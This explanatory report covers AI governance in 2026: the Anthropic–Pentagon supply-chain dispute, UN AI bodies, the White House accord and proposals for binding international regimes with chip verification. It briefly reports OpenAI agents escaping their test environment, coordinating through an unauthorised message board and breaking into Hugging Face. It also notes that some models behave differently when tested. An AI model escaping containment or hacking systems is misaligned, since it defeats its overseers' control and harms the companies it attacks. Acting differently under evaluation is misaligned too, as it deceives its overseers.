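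The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026 he also said the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry.

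At the end of February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had mostly associated with foreign adversaries. Formal notices under two laws followed on 4 March. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

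Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's speech (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. It did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions, and it judged the company under this law by "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors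 that this designation remains in force despite the ruling in California.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

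The military's worry about dependence is reasonable, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain missions, whereas a tank manufacturer has no such control over a tank it has delivered. Still, the designation did not get the Pentagon the unrestricted model it had asked for. It excluded one supplier, which the Pentagon had to replace with others. The government's actions were also hard to reconcile. In June, while the Pentagon was removing Claude as a risk, the Commerce Department considered Mythos 5 useful enough to restore it to federal agencies before the public could use any comparable Anthropic model.

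If the government had built Claude itself, officials could have argued about autonomous weapons inside the chain of command. Because a private company developed it, the argument became a contract dispute and then a constitutional one. A company's refusal can bring a military plan into public view, but relying on such refusals makes the limits on military AI depend on which supplier the Pentagon picks. It would be better for Congress to set them.

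### How a UN resolution reaches a company

Executives of AI companies can brief the Security Council, but its resolutions bind their companies only through national or EU law. American presidents usually implement them by executive order, partly under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, while the EU adopts regulations that apply directly to companies.

A government can also decide not to apply a Security Council resolution, which may leave companies legally free to violate it. In 1968 the Council ordered all states to stop importing goods from Rhodesia, where a white-minority government had declared independence. Three years later the US Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which reopened the American market to Rhodesian chrome, and American metal companies resumed their purchases. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that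 the imports violated US obligations to the UN but held that Congress had the power to allow them. Congress did not restore the ban until 1977.

Private ownership adds a step, because a resolution binds the state, which must then bind the company that operates the laboratory. This is a small obstacle when a government wants to comply, and a state that ran its own AI laboratory could be even less willing to restrain it. The Rhodesian imports continued because Congress wanted them to, and an AI resolution would likewise depend on whether the United States and China were willing to comply.

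### When a few companies are easier to control than many

To control AI hardware, a regulator can start with ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and a handful of cloud companies. Private ownership would be a much bigger problem if the hardware came from thousands of small firms. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, said in 2023 that controlling hardware was not the best governance imaginable, "but it's the best one we have available" (CyberScoop, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*).

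The argument works well when buyers cannot easily replace a supplier, its product is hard to copy, and a willing government has power over it. ASML meets all three conditions, which is why a Dutch licensing decision could keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. The large cloud companies meet them less well. A rule covering the five biggest owners of AI computing power would still miss 29% of the world total of about 20 million H100s. That is nearly 6 million H100s, enough for more than 7,000 clusters of the size at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

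Concentration also gives the companies bargaining power. A regulator can credibly threaten to close one of a thousand small suppliers, but not the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Any advantage that concentration gives regulators belongs mainly to the governments with jurisdiction over those companies. For Brazil or Kenya, a market run by five American firms may be harder to regulate than one with many local suppliers.

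Open-weight models weaken the argument further. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that gap persists, a rule that gets every leading closed developer to withhold a dangerous capability may work for only a few months before somebody publishes an open-weight model that has it. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS warned in CyberScoop's article that a single leak could have the same effect.

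Running a published model still requires chips. A criminal who wants to run one copy can buy or rent a few, and governments will not detect this through controls on large companies. A state that wants to run a million copies needs data centres, which governments can still restrict more easily because there are few suppliers. This concentration therefore gives governments more control over large-scale use than over who has a capability at all. Even that control may weaken as developers get the same performance from less hardware.

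### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

The US government has so far mostly asked the companies to control themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have:

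1. internal controls that monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing power, have not signed it.

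The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to have met by then. These dates make the promises easier to check. But a company could meet the December requirement for an auditor by hiring one with a narrow brief, and OpenAI already presents its agreements with the four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord.

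Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. Investors can have some trust in the results because the law prescribes what an audit must cover and, in the United States, a public board inspects the auditors. The accord has no such backing, although its text leaves open that the measures could become law later.

Competitors that voluntarily agree to limit what they produce also risk violating antitrust law. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

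The claim looks difficult to prove, since American courts generally require more than similar public statements to infer an agreement. But a company's lawyers may still advise caution. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

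The accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, but a president's encouragement does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. Sharing a test for biological risks is very different from fixing prices, and most cooperation of that kind is probably lawful. An agreement to delay more capable models would carry much more legal risk. A statute that set the same limit for every developer would avoid most of that risk, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its competitors.

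## What the UN does about AI now, and proposals for a binding regime

If either the US or China passed a law limiting how fast companies may improve their models, developers in the other country could carry on. Binding both would take an agreement between states, and the UN has none on AI. It has two general bodies on AI, but neither can bind a state or a company, and in 2026 UN members argued openly about whether any body should. Researchers have designed regimes with inspections and penalties, but none has been put into practice.

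### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess AI's risks, opportunities and impact. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and look for consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Under the resolution, both bodies cover only non-military AI, and the panel should inform policy without prescribing it.

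The panel cannot enter a laboratory, demand a developer's records or delay a release, and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. The Assembly could hardly have given them these powers over states, because its resolutions on these matters are only recommendations.

Even these weak bodies soon became controversial. The Assembly had created them by consensus, but in February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve until February 2029.

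The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, security and human rights. One of its main warnings is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

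The panel also publishes shorter briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), one brief in September described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face. Such briefs help governments with no AI laboratory of their own check what companies tell them. But the panel depends on disclosure. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both published accounts of the break-in, and if they had not, the panel would have had no power to investigate.

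The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. It resulted in a summary by the two co-chairs of what participants discussed and where their views seemed to be converging. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, recurring themes included human rights, the protection of children and the gap between rich and poor countries. Developing countries wanted help to build and govern AI themselves as well as access to other people's systems. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

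### What the companies asked the Security Council for

The Security Council had discussed AI before, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France, which held the presidency, invited Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They had a recent case to discuss, a break-in that involved about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, by Hugging Face's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

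Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted fast systems for reporting incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar request, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) divides into three parts:

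- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to evaluate the most advanced models and verify one another's commitments;
- common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other states of serious incidents.

The ban would add less than it seems to, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw such work by private actors. Verification would be new, but nobody has yet built a system for it.

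Bengio went further than the executives. He called for a common definition of incidents and a shared system for reporting them, but also for the licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc, and for binding international frameworks, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He rejected the developers' argument that competition forces them to hurry, telling the Council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it and could slow down.

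Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about powerful AI in the hands of a few. He suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do and wanted wider use of open-source tools. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, his practical reason was that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools came with more restrictions.

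### How the governments answered

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Kratsios accepted that governments should share good practice and pointed to American work with developers on testing and cybersecurity. But he wanted each country to make its own rules, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

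China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also criticized major powers that use monopoly to stay ahead, and said AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it promoted at a UN briefing in July, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026).

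China risks little by taking this position as long as Washington refuses. "Global governance" could mean more aid, more open-source software and fewer American chip controls, all of which would suit Beijing. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories would be much better evidence of what China would accept, but press accounts of Fu's speech mention none.

Britain and France responded to the warnings by calling for common rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments must be able to see what AI companies are doing. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", partly through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the task to regulating nuclear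 technology (Financial Express, *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*). He wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Russia preferred to leave controls to each state, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

Three of the five permanent members spoke for some kind of global rules, but the United States, which has the strongest models, spoke against them. It can use its veto to stop the Council from imposing any.

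### The US–China incident channel

The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. At their summit that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the next exchange is due no later than November 2026.

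Neither the United States nor China explained what counted as an incident, how their hotline would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and that the United States would not share its advances.

The channel could still help in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's systems, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But the government giving the explanation decides how much to reveal, and the other side has no right to check it. The arrangement also doesn't limit what either country may build.

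### Two decisions in November

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the UN's count as 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. It also opposes monopolies by a few countries and corporations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

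The vote is a poor guide to how many states want AI governance. The opponents included Britain, which had just asked for global standards. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had properly begun. Mexico voted in favour but wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the two bodies. Still, states had agreed on those mandates without a vote only fifteen months earlier, and their failure to agree now on a non-binding resolution makes a binding one look remote.

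The UN discusses military AI separately. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. 72news.ru, apparently referring to the same decision, describes it as a postponement until 2028, which is also a fair description.

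In his last weeks as Secretary-General, António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks by late 2027, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### Three designs for a binding regime

A binding regime needs a standard that a state can be seen to meet or break, a way of checking, and a penalty. Most of the requests made to the Security Council in September concerned standards and reporting. Three older proposals also cover what happens after a breach:

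| Design | Standard | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic-style agency | Safety rules for projects above a set level of ability or computing power | Inspectors visit data centres and test models | The agency reports the state to the Security Council |
| Certification of states | Minimum rules that each state applies to its own developers | An international body audits the state's laws and regulators | Members refuse it chips and refuse products that depend on its AI |
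| A chip treaty | A ceiling on the size of training runs and a duty to register chips | Inspectors count chips and check what they are running | Members cut off supplies and, as a last resort, disable the data centre |

Two hypothetical cases show where these designs would work. The first is a small state with a data centre where foreign companies rent 100,000 imported H100s. An H100 performs at most about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that. At that rate, the site could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American rule on model weights, in about 29 days. The second is a great power with its own developers and chip factories and a veto in the Security Council.

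#### An agency modelled on the IAEA

The best-known proposal of this kind is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international authority for any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they released a model. Altman's requests to the Security Council three years later were more modest, but Barrot's comparison with the atom shows that the idea persists.

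A state that accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. If they cannot account for some material, or the state keeps them out, the agency's board judges whether the state has broken its obligations. The board can then report the state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, and the Council decides whether to impose sanctions.

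Under a binding AI regime, states would declare large data centres and training runs instead of uranium. An inspector could count the chips, compare the site's electricity use with its records and test a finished model for dangerous abilities. Copied model weights would be much harder to find. A good test result would not prove that the model was safe, because a developer might not know how to draw out its worst behaviour, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

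The agency's history also shows the weakness of relying on declarations. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were checking the material it had declared. States responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places. An AI agency would need similar access from the start.

In the small state, inspections could work well. A site with 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide from satellites or from anyone who knows the local electricity grid. Checking what the tenants are training would be harder, because the host government may know nothing about it and a foreign developer would resist showing its code to an international inspector. The treaty would therefore have to bind the developer's home state as well as the host.

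A binding regime would be much harder to enforce against a great power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection, but not their weapons programmes. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect nearly every state except those with the most capable models. Even if the rules were the same for every state, the agency could only report a great power's breach to the Security Council, where the offender has a veto.

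#### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify states, without relying on the Security Council. Each state would regulate the developers on its territory. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

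Aviation, one of the models for the proposal, shows how such a penalty works. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico reformed its oversight and recovered its rating in September 2023. The American inspectors had assessed the regulator rather than each airline's planes, and the airlines' lost business gave the Mexican government a reason to act.

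Such an audit could establish whether a state had passed the required laws, employed people able to test models, and punished companies that broke the rules. It would be unlikely to uncover a secret training run, especially one the government had ordered. The proposal also leaves out military AI. The British plan for one set of global standards resembles the proposal's first step, but Miliband did not propose certification or a trade penalty.

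The small state would have strong reasons to comply, because without certification it could not buy new chips and its tenants could not sell their AI products to most of the world. It might still pass good laws and enforce them badly, as many governments have done with export controls. But the auditors would have only one large data centre to ask about, so they would notice neglect more easily.

Denying chips to a great power would do little if its own factories could make good enough ones, which China's cannot yet do. Banning imports of products that depend on AI would hurt a large exporter more, but it would also hurt its customers. As AI spreads through design offices and factories, almost any car or medicine could fall under the ban, and a customs officer cannot tell by inspecting a car which model helped design it.

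Members would probably have to narrow the ban to things they can trace, such as cloud services, access to models and AI chips, which would make it practical but much weaker. They might also hesitate to use it against a major trading partner, just as governments hesitate to sanction the largest banks. The regime would do nothing about open-weight models from the uncertified state.

#### Registering chips and inspecting data centres

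A treaty between a few states could start by controlling the hardware. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed proposal for one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute, an American non-profit, expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if developers build it soon. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China, forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of smaller ones. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility.

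At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations, so a cluster too small to require registration is also too slow to be much use. The American rule of November 2026, by comparison, applies to data centres only when they supply restricted companies with the equivalent of 758 H100s, which could reach the ceiling in 39 days.

Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep a full record of its training runs. An inspector would then pick chips at random and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each fingerprint.

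Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a fraction f of the chips are working on something undeclared and the inspector examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the chips are being used to cheat, an inspector who samples 30 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If one in a hundred is being used to cheat, the inspector needs to sample about 300 for roughly the same chance. In the small state's data centre, that is 300 out of 100,000 chips.

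The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints, and neither assumption is safe yet. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but many of the devices do not exist, and nobody has tested them against a government determined to cheat.

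Undeclared chips are a more immediate problem. Suppose China joined the treaty and its declaration missed only 1% of its smuggled chips. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, that would be 2,900 H100s, which could reach 10^24 operations in about ten days if connected in one place. They would need almost three years to reach a higher ceiling of 10^26. A low ceiling therefore requires a nearly complete register, while a higher one allows more dangerous training. This trade-off gets worse as training methods improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations.

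In the small state, suppliers could record every chip before it arrived, and inspectors could look for it afterwards. If some were missing, members could stop selling replacements and spare parts. The proposal also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or destroy a cluster. A small state might well believe that threat. But if members carried it out, they could lose most of what they knew about its chips, just as inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing of its nuclear sites.

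A great power could make chips without registering them, so inspectors would need to go into its factories and compare their output with purchases of silicon, memory and equipment. For now, China's shortage of memory and lithography machines limits how many chips it could make in secret. If China overcomes that shortage, the treaty will depend much more on access to its factories.

Attacking a great power's data centres would risk a war, so the realistic penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops complying too. Arms control between Washington and Moscow worked this way. Under the New START treaty, each could make up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces, and no court or council had authority over them. This was enough while both wanted the limits. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

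A chip treaty is therefore the only one of the three designs with a penalty that works between great powers without the Security Council. But the threat to resume an AI race deters only governments that want to avoid one. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Arab News. If he believes that, he has little reason to accept a ceiling, although he might change his mind if the lead disappeared or an accident frightened him.

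### Would a binding regime protect the leaders?

States without leading developers have good reason to distrust all three designs. A ceiling on training lets those who already have models keep them. Expensive safety standards are easier for OpenAI or Alibaba to meet than for a new company in Nairobi. And the states that supply chips would decide who had broken the rules. Fu's complaint about a rich countries' game was self-interested, since it came from one of the two leading countries, but many governments share it. The Geneva summary shows how much they want the means to build AI themselves.

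The usual reply is that a regime could promise its members access in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain: states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy and could expect help with it. An AI regime could offer its members rented computing power, use of the best models, and training for their regulators. Certification provides some of this access, because a certified state can buy chips that others cannot.

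Countries sometimes misused nuclear aid. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Remote access to AI is safer for the supplier, which can monitor use and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the supplier's ability to cut off access also makes the promise of access less valuable to the customer. A government asked to give up its own AI programme in exchange for access would remember that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide after one letter from Washington.

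The IAEA has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its normal supply is interrupted for political reasons. An AI agency could run its own data centres in several countries and guarantee members a share of the computing power. It would also need copies of good models that no single government could withdraw, which today probably means open-weight models. But chips and models go out of date within a few years, whereas uranium lasts for decades, so the leading states would have to keep updating the reserve with technology they would rather not share.
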